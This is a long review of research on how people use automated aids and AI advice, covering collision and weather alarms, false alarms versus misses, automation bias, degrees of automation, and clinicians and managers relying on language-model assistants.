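The balance between misses and false alarms depends on the alarm threshold, the amount of evidence an aid needs before it sounds. A collision-avoidance system might estimate how close another ship will pass and sound if that distance is under half a mile. If the designer raises the limit to one mile, the system will catch more real hazards but also sound for more ships that would have passed safely. Reducing both kinds of error at once takes better sensors or better calculations, which raise the aid's sensitivity (*d′*).

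*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a study of simulated mine detection, used an aid with two threshold settings. The aid had a *d′* of 2.00 and an accuracy of 83% at both settings. In 100 cases, half of them with a mine, one setting produced 6 false alarms and 11 misses, and the other produced 12 false alarms and 5 misses. The accuracy figure does not show this difference, which would matter to someone walking across the minefield.

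### How many of the alarms are real?

An operator who hears an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be real. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are real, and the negative predictive value is the share of silences that are correct. Both depend on how common hazards are as well as on how accurate the aid is.

Suppose a ship meets 1,000 others, and 20 of them are real hazards. The aid catches 90% of the hazards and gives a false alarm for 5% of the harmless ships.

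| | Hazard | No hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Silence | 2 | 931 | 933 |

The aid is right in 949 of the 1,000 cases, or about 95%. But only 18 of its 67 alarms are real, a positive predictive value of 27%. When it stays silent, it is right in 931 of 933 cases, a negative predictive value of 99.8%. The false alarms outnumber the hits because there are 49 times as many harmless ships as dangerous ones. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, since an aid that never sounded would be right 98% of the time.

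Raising the threshold makes the alarms more believable but catches fewer hazards. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% without improving the aid's sensitivity would lower the hit rate from 90% to about 73%. The aid would produce about 10 false alarms instead of 49, and roughly 60% of its alarms would be real, but it would miss five or six hazards instead of two.

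Hazards are usually much more common in experiments than at sea. If half of the 1,000 ships were hazards, the same aid would give 450 hits and 25 false alarms, and 95% of its alarms would be real. People who follow nearly every alarm in such an experiment may ignore many alarms from the same aid on a real ship.

Ignoring alarms is sometimes sensible. Schuler sets out an analysis by Yang (2024) of when to act on an alarm at once, when to ignore it and when to check it first. Suppose a right decision earns one point, a wrong one costs one point, and checking costs half a point but always reveals the truth. If a share *p* of alarms are real, the average payoffs are

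- acting at once: *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1
- ignoring the alarm: (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*
- checking first: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

Checking has the highest expected payoff when *p* is between 25% and 75%, so the alarms in the example, 27% of which are real, are only just worth checking. But in these payoffs, a miss is no worse than a false alarm. If ignoring a real hazard loses 100 points, ignoring alarms has the highest expected payoff only when fewer than about one in 200 is real. An officer who ignores alarms because most are false may therefore be making a serious mistake.

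### What people do with alarms and silence

Schuler's meta-analysis covered 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once and had an aid for one of them. The table shows how strongly compliance, checking and reliance on silence varied with the two predictive values.

| Behaviour | Depends on | Slope | Average rate | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on an alarm without checking | Positive predictive value | 0.74 | 44% | 12 |
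| Checking after an alarm | Positive predictive value | −0.52 | 59% | 3 |
| Relying on silence without checking | Negative predictive value | 0.89 | 60% | 9 |
| Checking during silence | Negative predictive value | −0.90 | 35% | 2 |

A slope of 0.74 means that when the share of alarms that were real was 10 percentage points higher, people acted on alarms without checking about 7 points more often. The slopes for compliance and reliance on silence did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.37). Checking seemed to fall more steeply with correct silences than with correct alarms, but that difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.08) and is based on very few articles.

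The fitted lines suggest that people switch from mostly checking alarms to mostly following them when about 70% are real. Schuler notes that this is close to the 70% accuracy below which Wickens and Dixon found that aids did harm, and suggests that people check when they should. But the first figure is the share of alarms that are real, and the second is the aid's overall accuracy. The collision aid in the example is 95% accurate, far above Wickens and Dixon's threshold, yet only 27% of its alarms are real.

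An experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010), described by Schuler, suggests that people react more strongly to misses than to false alarms. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant. When the share of real alarms fell from 90% to 70%, they acted on alarms without checking about 25% less. Their unchecked reliance on silence dropped by the same amount when the share of correct silences fell only from 98% to 93%. Gérard and Manzey thought that participants were especially keen to avoid missing a fault. The contrast is smaller when the changes are measured by error rates. False alarms tripled from 10% to 30% of all alarms, while wrong silences increased from 2% to 7% of all silences, a factor of 3.5.

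People also respond differently to unreliable alarms when they can check them. Manzey and colleagues (2014) ran four experiments with a similar simulated plant. When participants could not check and few alarms were real, they ignored many of them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. When they could check, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort. But they began to ignore alarms again when the experimenters made their other task harder. An officer may therefore ignore alarms on a busy watch that they would check on a quiet one.

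### Do false alarms also make people doubt silence?

In papers from 2001 and 2004, Meyer argued that compliance, or acting on an alarm, is a separate response from reliance on silence. An operator deciding whether to act on an alarm should consider only how many alarms are real, and one deciding whether to relax while the aid is quiet should consider only how many silences are correct. False alarms should therefore reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance on silence. An officer whose aid sounds for every fishing boat has reason to doubt its alarms, but can be fairly sure there is no danger when it is silent.

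Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a technical report that became a journal article in 2007, found that people do not keep the two apart so neatly. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a moving target while they watched a gauge that was hard to read. They had to press a key if the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had aids that were right 60% of the time:

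- The false-alarm-prone aid caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 safe trials.
- The miss-prone aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

Students knew which kind of mistake to expect. The misses did not reduce compliance. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to real alarms in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as those with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). Those with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds, presumably because they checked the gauge first. Even so, they acted on 35% of the false alarms, whereas students with the miss-prone aid overlooked only 5% of the failures it missed.

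The false alarms also seemed to make students rely less on the aid's silence. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so students could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But while the aid was silent, they tracked the target less accurately than students with the perfect aid did, which suggests they were watching the gauge anyway.

The timing of the alarms may also explain this. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. Silence early in a trial usually meant only that the alarm had not sounded yet, so students had good reason to look at the gauge in preparation. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation but noted that these students responded to alarms more slowly, when preparation should have made them faster. They also suggested that frequent alarms are distracting, and that false alarms damage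 trust in the whole aid because people notice them more easily than misses. Rice (2009) also attributed the asymmetry to how noticeable false alarms are.

*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) tested that idea by making both kinds of mistake equally visible. Sixty students in Israel looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image, they saw a red cue if the system judged that the digit was present and a green cue if it judged that the digit was absent. After answering, they learned whether they were right. For two groups, red cues were right 90% of the time and green cues either 75% or 95% of the time. For the other two groups, the rates for red and green were swapped. The researchers measured how far each cue shifted students' answers compared with trials that had no cues.

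The accuracy of the red cues affected how students used the green ones, but the accuracy of the green cues had no significant effect on how they used the red ones. When red cues were right only 75% of the time, students gave green cues no measurable weight, even though green cues were right 90% of the time. False alarms therefore reduced reliance on "all clear" cues, although they were no easier to see than misses. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may pay more attention to alarms however the information is presented, or may be so afraid of missing something that any doubt about the aid makes them ignore an all-clear. The evidence that misses don't affect compliance is weaker, because with only 15 students in each group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest effect.

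In a newer experiment that also matched how noticeable the errors were, 68 people monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026, *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*). *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025), a presentation of the same work, lists four versions of the aid. One was always right and three were right 70% of the time, including one prone to false alarms and one prone to misses. False alarms and misses lowered trust ratings by similar amounts, but people complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the false-alarm-prone one when it stayed silent.

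This supports Meyer's distinction between the two behaviours, but it does not show that they are independent. Dixon and colleagues found the same pattern. When the aid was correctly silent, students with the false-alarm-prone aid agreed with it 92% of the time, compared with 82% for the miss-prone aid. False alarms could still reduce reliance on silence, but by less than misses do. To settle whether the behaviours are independent, researchers would need to compare a perfect aid with one that gives false alarms but never misses, in a task where silence does not simply mean that an alarm is on its way.

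According to Yamani, trust ratings in the drone experiment statistically accounted for the effect of errors on compliance, but not for their effect on reliance on silence. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, which reports an earlier experiment with 88 people, offers a possible reason. It proposes that trust affects behaviour only when the operator faces a noticeable choice that involves some risk. Because silence doesn't make the officer decide what to do, as an alarm does, an officer may rely on it without considering whether it deserves trust.

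Doubts about one aid can also spread to another. In Jackson (2026), *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, participants monitored two drones. When one was unreliable, they trusted and used the other less, even though it was perfectly reliable. An officer on a ship's bridge might likewise doubt the instruments beside an alarm that often sounds for no reason.

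Designers may still have reason to prefer false alarms to misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), an experiment with student pilots, alerts that gave four false alarms for every miss led to better performance than alerts with equal numbers of each. If checking an alarm takes a moment and a miss could be fatal, a low alarm threshold may be the better choice even if it annoys the operator.

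False alarms can also do harm outside the control room, including in weather warnings. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked people to decide whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and a decision aid's advice. According to PreventionWeb, a website on disaster risk, the study provided the first evidence that false alarms make people less likely to act on weather warnings. Studies of how people respond to real hurricanes and tornadoes have had mixed results.

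### Does the cause of a mistake matter?

A forecast can be wrong because the weather is hard to predict or because the forecasting program has a fault. People might forgive the program for missing an unpredictable storm but not for a calculation error. In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, Short (2026) tested this in two experiments with 208 and 163 students, who advised a school that had to close if at least six inches of snow fell. The forecasts pointed to the right decision in either 70% or 90% of cases.

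In half of each student's trials, the screen also showed weather data. In one experiment, the data always matched the forecast, so a wrong forecast looked like bad luck. In the other, the data matched the snow that later fell, so a careful student could see that the program had miscalculated. Students followed the forecasts about equally often in the two experiments (*p* = 0.33), but their final trust was lower in the experiment with miscalculations (*p* = 0.04).

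That difference is weak evidence that the cause of an error matters. If anything, it was larger in the trials without weather data, where students in the two experiments saw the same thing and had no way to tell why a forecast was wrong. The two groups of students may have differed to begin with. Several students also found the weather data confusing, so some may not have noticed the miscalculations.

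Short found that students were less willing to follow forecasts close to the six-inch limit. This was sensible, because all the errors that could lead to a wrong decision came from forecasts within two inches of it. People seem to expect mistakes on close calls, but how do they react to a mistake on a case that looks easy?

### Mistakes on easy cases

Madhavan and colleagues (2006) had people search for targets with the help of an aid. In one experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In another, its mistakes were either misses or false alarms, and it made them either only on difficult trials or on both easy and difficult ones. People whose aid failed on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials, where they most needed help. They seem to have reasoned that an aid that cannot handle easy cases cannot handle hard ones either.

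That reasoning holds for most people, since someone who cannot add will not do well at algebra. It is less reliable for AI models, which can fail at tasks that people find simple and succeed at tasks that people find very hard. Researchers call this uneven ability a jagged frontier. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to this unevenness, using an AI tool that drew diagrams from written instructions.

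The 577 participants, all US adults, first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. Before seeing each result, they guessed whether the tool would succeed, and earned $0.10 for each correct guess. The simplest diagram had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes with a fork or similar complication. Depending on the group, the tool failed on one, three or five of the ten, either the simplest or the most complex. The diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty, starting with either the easiest or the hardest, and a summary afterwards showed how many the tool had got wrong.

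Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on eight new diagrams, writing the instructions themselves. Each success earned them $0.50. The bidding followed the same rules as in the Osaka share-price experiment, so participants had no reason to misstate what the chance was worth to them. They did not see the results of their instructions until the end.

Average bids fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Both drops were statistically significant. Average bids did not differ significantly between people who had seen errors on easy diagrams ($0.23) and those who had seen errors on hard diagrams ($0.25; *p* = 0.161). The difficulty of the diagrams did not matter more after several errors than after one.

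The bids also responded only weakly to the number of errors, falling by 6 cents between one error and five. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate, and cared only about average winnings, would have lowered their bid by 20 cents, from $0.45 after one error to $0.35 after three and $0.25 after five. People may have bid low because they doubted their own instructions, but if that doubt had reduced every bid in the same proportion, the average after five errors would have been about $0.15 instead of $0.21.

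Easy errors mattered in the target-detection experiments but not clearly in this one. The simplest of several possible explanations is that the effect on bids was too small to detect. The estimated difference was about one cent, with a margin of error of roughly two cents, so the true effect could be as large as that of two extra errors, which lowered bids by two or three cents.

Whether easy errors reduce trust more than hard ones may also depend on how trust is measured. Anthis and colleagues cite two earlier studies that measured beliefs, by Papenmeier and colleagues (2022) and by Raux and Dreyfuss (2025), in which people thought a system was less accurate if it had failed on easy tasks. In the diagram experiment, easy errors also weakened people's belief that AI would help them perform well significantly more than hard errors did. But when people had to act on their beliefs by bidding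 real money, their bids did not clearly show the same difference.

People could also react sensibly to the tool's errors without changing their average bid. Of the eight new diagrams, two were easier, four were of medium difficulty and two were harder. Someone who had watched the tool fail on simple diagrams could reasonably bid less for the easy ones and more for the hard ones, which would leave the average about the same. The experiment made such patterns easy to learn by grouping the errors at one end of the difficulty range and showing the diagrams in order. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an unusual pattern of errors as long as they can see what it is. They give the example of a calculator, which people use without hesitation even though it is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else. They propose another experiment in which the errors are harder to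 predict.

The effect of errors on trust may also depend on how visible they are. When people search for targets, they are more likely to notice a mistake on an easy trial, because they can see the target for themselves. Errors on easy trials might reduce trust more because people catch more of them. In the diagram experiment, everyone could compare the drawing with the original sketch, and the summary counted all the errors, so errors on hard diagrams were as easy to notice as those on easy ones.

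Familiarity with AI may also have mattered. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five easy errors bid significantly less than those who had seen five hard ones. People who followed AI more closely showed no such difference, perhaps because they already expected it to make odd mistakes. Anthis and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis of many subgroups, so another experiment would need to confirm it.

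Whether an error on an easy case should reduce trust depends on what it implies about other cases. Suppose a ship's aid misses a large tanker in clear weather. The officer might conclude that it will do even worse with a small boat in fog, which is reasonable if the cases that are hard for the officer are also hard for the aid. But if the aid missed the tanker because of a software fault that affects only ships at anchor, the officer should watch anchored ships more closely and can keep using the aid for the small boat.

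## What changes when the system does more of the job?

One collision-avoidance aid plots the tracks of nearby ships and leaves the rest to the officer, while another steers the ship. Both may be right equally often and make the same kinds of mistake, but they leave the officer with very different work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) described such differences by dividing a job into four stages at which an aid can help:

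- gathering information, such as detecting other ships and showing them on a screen;
- analysing it, such as predicting how close each ship will pass;
- choosing an action, such as recommending a turn to starboard;
- carrying the action out, such as making the turn.

An aid can do more or less at each stage. At the third stage, for example, it might offer the officer five possible turns or only one. Its degree of automation is higher if it does more within a stage or also covers later stages. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) use alarms as an example. An alarm that names the problem has a higher degree of automation than one that only signals that something is wrong, and an alarm that also advises a response has a higher degree still. The definition ranks aids but does not measure how far apart they are. It also cannot rank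 an aid that analyses everything and recommends nothing against one that analyses little but recommends an action.

Information-systems researchers use a simpler distinction that goes back to Silver (1991). Informative guidance gives people relevant facts or analysis without telling them what to do, and suggestive guidance recommends a choice. Informative guidance covers the first two stages, and suggestive guidance begins at the third.

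Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared two kinds of aid for pilots who encountered icing in flight. One aid told pilots whether the ice was on the wings or the tail, and the other also recommended what to do. Both helped pilots make more correct decisions when the information was right. When it was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though the aircraft's motion contradicted the aid. The harm was greater with the aid that made recommendations. Rovira and colleagues (2007) found a similar pattern in a simulated military command task.

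### Three aids for the same job

Manzey and colleagues tested whether the degree of automation matters when every aid makes the same diagnosis. Fifty-six engineering students in Berlin looked after the simulated life-support system of a space capsule, which ran by itself until a valve or sensor failed. The student then had to identify which of nine faults had occurred, order the right repair and control the affected system by hand for the 60 seconds the repair took. Meanwhile, the student had to record carbon dioxide levels every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

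Fourteen students had no aid. The others, in groups of 14, each had one of three:

- a diagnosis aid, which named the fault;
- an advice aid, which also listed the actions to take;
- a full aid, which also carried out those actions once the student approved.

All students worked by hand in the first and last of five 40-minute blocks. In the middle three, the aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong at the end of the fourth block. The researchers had told students that their aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

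The aids helped when they were right. Students in the three aided groups diagnosed 81% to 86% of faults correctly in the first block, and nearly all of them once they had an aid. The group without an aid averaged 91% over the blocks in which the others had one. Workload ratings fell in every group, and most with the full aid.

| | Diagnosis aid | Advice aid | Full aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a fault | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
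| Time oxygen was out of range | 143 s | 138 s | 103 s |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

Oxygen control was better with the full aid, but the aid did much of the controlling, so we can learn little about the students from this result. The faster diagnosis is more informative because all three aids gave the same diagnoses, which means students with the full aid must have accepted them sooner. They also skipped more of the checks on the most complex faults, which students could confirm only by adjusting the system and watching what happened.

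In the last block, when everyone worked by hand again, students who had used the diagnosis or advice aid controlled the oxygen better than in the first block, probably because of practice. Students who had used the full aid did slightly worse than in the first block. No group became worse at diagnosing faults, perhaps because the students had kept checking diagnoses throughout.

The wrong diagnosis misled 18 of the 42 students who had an aid, whereas 13 of the 14 students without one diagnosed the same fault correctly. The degree of automation made no significant difference to how many were misled, although groups of 14 are too small to rule out a moderate effect. Aids that did more of the job did, however, leave students less ready to take over from them.

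### Where does the loss become steep?

Two of the three Berlin researchers later worked with American colleagues on a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the aids by degree of automation and by how well people performed with them. They then measured how closely the two rankings matched, using a correlation from −1 (opposite order) to +1 (same order).

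| Outcome | Average correlation with degree of automation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the aid works | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance by hand after the aid breaks down | −0.34 | 9 |
| Workload that people reported | −0.24 | 12 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |

More automation improves routine work and tends to reduce workload, but people do worse when they suddenly have to manage without it. The researchers called this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees have further to fall. The effect on workload is less consistent. Two experiments found that workload rose with more automation, and four found no relationship.

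The trade-off was sharpest in six experiments that compared aids that analyse information with aids that choose an action. In these experiments, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers suggest that choosing actions keeps people aware of what the system is doing, so an aid that chooses for them leaves them less prepared to take over. They advise designers to keep operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a difficult takeover would be a serious problem.

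The location of the line is less certain than those figures suggest. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the Berlin group. In one, the space-capsule experiment, students with the advice aid controlled the oxygen by hand afterwards about as well as those with the diagnosis aid. Performance fell only when the aid also carried out the actions, which is the next stage of automation. The correlations also measure how consistently performance fell as automation increased, not how much it fell, so a strong correlation could reflect a small loss.

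Lorenz and colleagues (2002) found the reverse in one experiment, which used an earlier version of the space-capsule task. Some operators had an aid that acted by itself unless they vetoed it. They took over better after a breakdown than operators whose aid only gave advice, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. The aid always waited for a fixed period before acting, so they could not save time by approving its plan quickly. Similarly, a ship's officer who has 30 seconds to veto a turn, and nothing else to do, may check the radar more carefully than one who can approve the turn immediately by pressing a button.

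### Failing to look, and looking without noticing

Researchers use two overlapping terms for what goes wrong when people follow a bad aid. Complacency means monitoring a system too little because it usually works. Automation bias, a term from Mosier and Skitka (1996), means relying on an aid's advice instead of properly checking the evidence. It can lead to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not report it, and errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice.

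An operator can make an error of commission with or without looking at the evidence. To separate these cases, Manzey and colleagues hid each reading of the life-support system until the student clicked on it, so that the computer recorded what each student had checked. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, seven had not opened all the readings they needed, while the other 11 had.

The timing suggests that those 11 students checked the readings too superficially to notice the contradiction, rather than noticing it and trusting the aid anyway. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual, as people do when something does not fit.

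A second experiment tested this by stopping the simulation as soon as students had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asking them what they had seen. All 88 students used the full aid, and 11 followed its mistake. Six of the 11 had not checked everything. Of the five who had, four could not correctly recall what the readings showed, and three of the four reported a normal nitrogen flow when it had been far too low. The remaining student had noticed all the contradictory evidence but could not clearly explain why he followed the aid anyway.

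Students therefore rarely deferred to the aid when they knew of evidence against it, but in this task the readings contradicted the aid unambiguously and the students had trained for hours to interpret them. Such deference may be more common where the evidence is open to interpretation. The result also matters to accident investigators, because a record that an officer opened the radar display does not prove that the officer took in what was on it.

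Half of the 88 students saw the aid make a mistake at the start of the session. Only two of those 44 followed the aid when it later made another error, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail. Trust ratings slowly recovered after the early mistake as the aid gave correct diagnoses, but the students who had seen it continued to check more of the necessary readings than the others did (97% against 92%). Whether the aid had been right five times or 20 times before the final error made no significant difference.

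People may defer to advice from other people much as they do to automated advice. Pearson, Dror and colleagues asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated (*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, 2026). Each face came with guidance that was right only half the time, and participants believed it came either from an AI or from people. On average, those who thought it came from an AI agreed with it on 48.4 faces, and those who thought it came from people agreed on 46.9. The difference was not significant.

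Participants agreed with correct guidance more often than with incorrect guidance, by about 13 faces out of 40. Pearson and colleagues concluded that participants had used the guidance strategically, but people would show such a gap even if they ignored it. In earlier research without guidance, people had judged these faces correctly about 72% of the time. Someone that accurate who ignored the guidance would agree with it on about 29 of the 40 faces where it was right and 11 of the 40 where it was wrong, a gap of 18. The observed gap of 13 corresponds to about 66% correct answers, so the guidance may well have made people less accurate.

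### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Goddard and colleagues (2012) reviewed studies of computer aids for clinical decisions and estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so if doctors working alone would make mistakes in 20% of a set of cases, wrong advice would raise that to about 25%.

Some later experiments found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms for signs of cancer. They were shown suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the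 time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

Newer trials have tested advice from language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, they lowered those scores by an average of about 28 points.

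That trial and the mammogram study compared wrong advice with right advice, so they do not show how well the doctors would have done with no advice. Part of the difference in performance could come from losing the benefit of good advice. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, included an unaided condition in a simulated air traffic control task and found that people made more errors with wrong advice than with none.

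*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared doctors' diagnoses with and without suggestions from an AI assistant. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. The assistant listened to every consultation but showed its suggestions in only some. Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with suggestions and 62% of those without.

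When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestions gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time, compared with 39% for doctors who could not. Difficult cases can mislead a doctor and an AI in the same way, so many of the shared errors that look like deference would have happened anyway. The remaining 17-point difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09), and the study, with 13 doctors, was too small to determine whether the suggestions caused it. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

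Checking the assistant's sources did not always protect doctors from its mistakes either. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology doctors an assistant that cited medical sources for its answers. Doctors answered each question alone, read the assistant's answer, judged whether the sources supported it and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. In 48 cases, a doctor was right at first and the assistant was wrong. Of these, doctors gave up their correct answer in 15 of the 23 where they thought a source supported the assistant, but in only two of the 25 where they did not.

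Unlike most of the Berlin students, these doctors had considered the evidence and found it convincing. But the experiment did not vary the sources independently of the answers, so the direction of the effect is uncertain. Doctors already inclined to accept an answer may have judged its sources more generously.

How much harm wrong advice does in practice also depends on how often the aid is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without an AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (about 2%). In 32 observations (0.6%), pathologists became less accurate after seeing its output, and only 12 of those met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. The mammogram study made 30% of the later suggestions wrong. Experiments with so many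 planted errors can show how people react to bad advice, but they can't be used to estimate how often it will hurt patients.

### Poor performance despite low trust

People who distrust an aid may still do badly with it. In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning* (Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman, 2022), 247 online workers assigned delivery trucks to regions to earn as much revenue as possible. They saw four maps, each with a plan from a different computer program, and could change the plan before submitting it. The plans earned 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the best possible revenue.

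Participants gave more trust and higher rankings to the programs with better plans. But they scored significantly lower with every imperfect plan than with the perfect one. Frame and colleagues suggest that participants anchored on the plan on the screen, meaning they started from it and changed it too little, even when they knew it was poor. An officer who doubts a recommended turn of 30 degrees might settle on 20 without asking whether to turn at all.

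Anchoring is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. No participants planned routes from scratch, so we can't tell whether a poor plan was worse than none. Participants with the perfect plan only had to leave it alone, which would give them an advantage even if nobody was anchored. Trust was also only weakly related to plan quality, which explained between 1.5% and 6.5% of the variation in trust on each map. The experiment does show that a drop in trust alone does not repair a bad plan, because people must also find the errors and work out something better.

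### Do people and AI do better together than either alone?

Designers often keep a person in charge in the hope that the person and the aid will catch each other's mistakes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people working alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams tended to do better than either partner alone when the person was the better one. When the AI was better, teams tended to do worse than the AI alone, as one would expect if people follow a better AI only some of the time and cannot tell when it is wrong.

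Medical trials show the same problem. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), doctors who could use GPT-4 did not diagnose cases significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, and GPT-4 alone did better than both groups. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later trials in which AI improved doctors' performance, one on decisions about patient care and one on diagnosis. Doctors using AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone in either trial.

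The dermatology results imply a similar gap. In the counts that Chanda and colleagues report, the assistant was right in 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Doctors scored 71% alone and 83% with its help, but would have scored higher by always copying its answer. They kept their own right answers in 31 cases where the assistant was wrong. In another 171 cases, they were wrong at first and the assistant was right, but they failed to adopt its answer in 61 of them.

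Lack of time seems to be only one reason people waste good advice. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, which reports two experiments on time pressure, also found that people using an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. The aid reduced the harm from time pressure only when its advice came after people had made their own assessment.

These comparisons show that adding a human check to a good aid can lower accuracy, so designers need evidence that the person catches more errors than they introduce. The comparisons do not justify removing the doctor, because written cases usually supply the relevant facts, whereas in a clinic someone has to examine the patient and decide what to ask.

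### A conversational assistant or a dashboard?

Language models can also take over the early stages of a job and leave the decision to the operator. A factory manager who wants to know why energy use has risen can search the charts on a dashboard, or ask an assistant to find and combine the figures. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in a study of 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries. Each manager had the same simulated factory data and solved the same three problems, from easiest to hardest. The only difference was whether they used a dashboard or an assistant based on GPT-4o.

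Managers with the assistant reported less mental workload, but the reduction was less than half as large on the hardest problems as on the easiest. Overall, accuracy and speed did not differ significantly.

| Problem | Accuracy with assistant | Accuracy with dashboard | Time with assistant | Time with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93% | 86% | 81 s | 118 s |
| Middle | 87% | 83% | 209 s | 181 s |
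| Hardest | 47% | 50% | 380 s | 339 s |

The assistant was clearly faster only on the easiest problem, which asked for the day with the lowest energy consumption. Its small lead in accuracy also disappeared by the hardest problem. Figliè and colleagues think that harder problems require people to compare many figures at once, which is easier when a dashboard keeps them all in view. In a conversation, people have to remember earlier answers or scroll back to them.

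Practice could also explain part of the change. The problems always came in the same order, so managers with the dashboard may have been slow at first because they were still learning where to find things. A study that varied the order, or gave managers a week to get used to either tool, could separate the effects of practice and difficulty.

The lower workload did not make managers more willing to act on the assistant's answers alone. But they were more willing to rely on the assistant than on the dashboard if they could first verify the information with another analytical tool. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining the assistant and the dashboard, so managers can ask a question in ordinary language and check the answer against charts that stay on the screen.

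## What happens when guidance comes too often?

Unlike the factory managers, who got answers from a conversational assistant only when they asked a question, doctors who prescribe drugs by computer get warnings without asking. The prescribing system compares each order with the patient's record and shows an alert if, for example, the record lists an allergy to the drug. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert and proceed with the order unchanged. The system stores its alerts and the orders that follow, so hospitals hold records of millions of these decisions.

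### How often do doctors override alerts?

Doctors override most alerts, and in some places the share has grown. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) describes a study by Topaz and colleagues of drug-allergy alerts at two large US academic medical centres. The override rate rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013, so the share of alerts doctors followed fell by about a quarter, from 16.7% to 12.4%.

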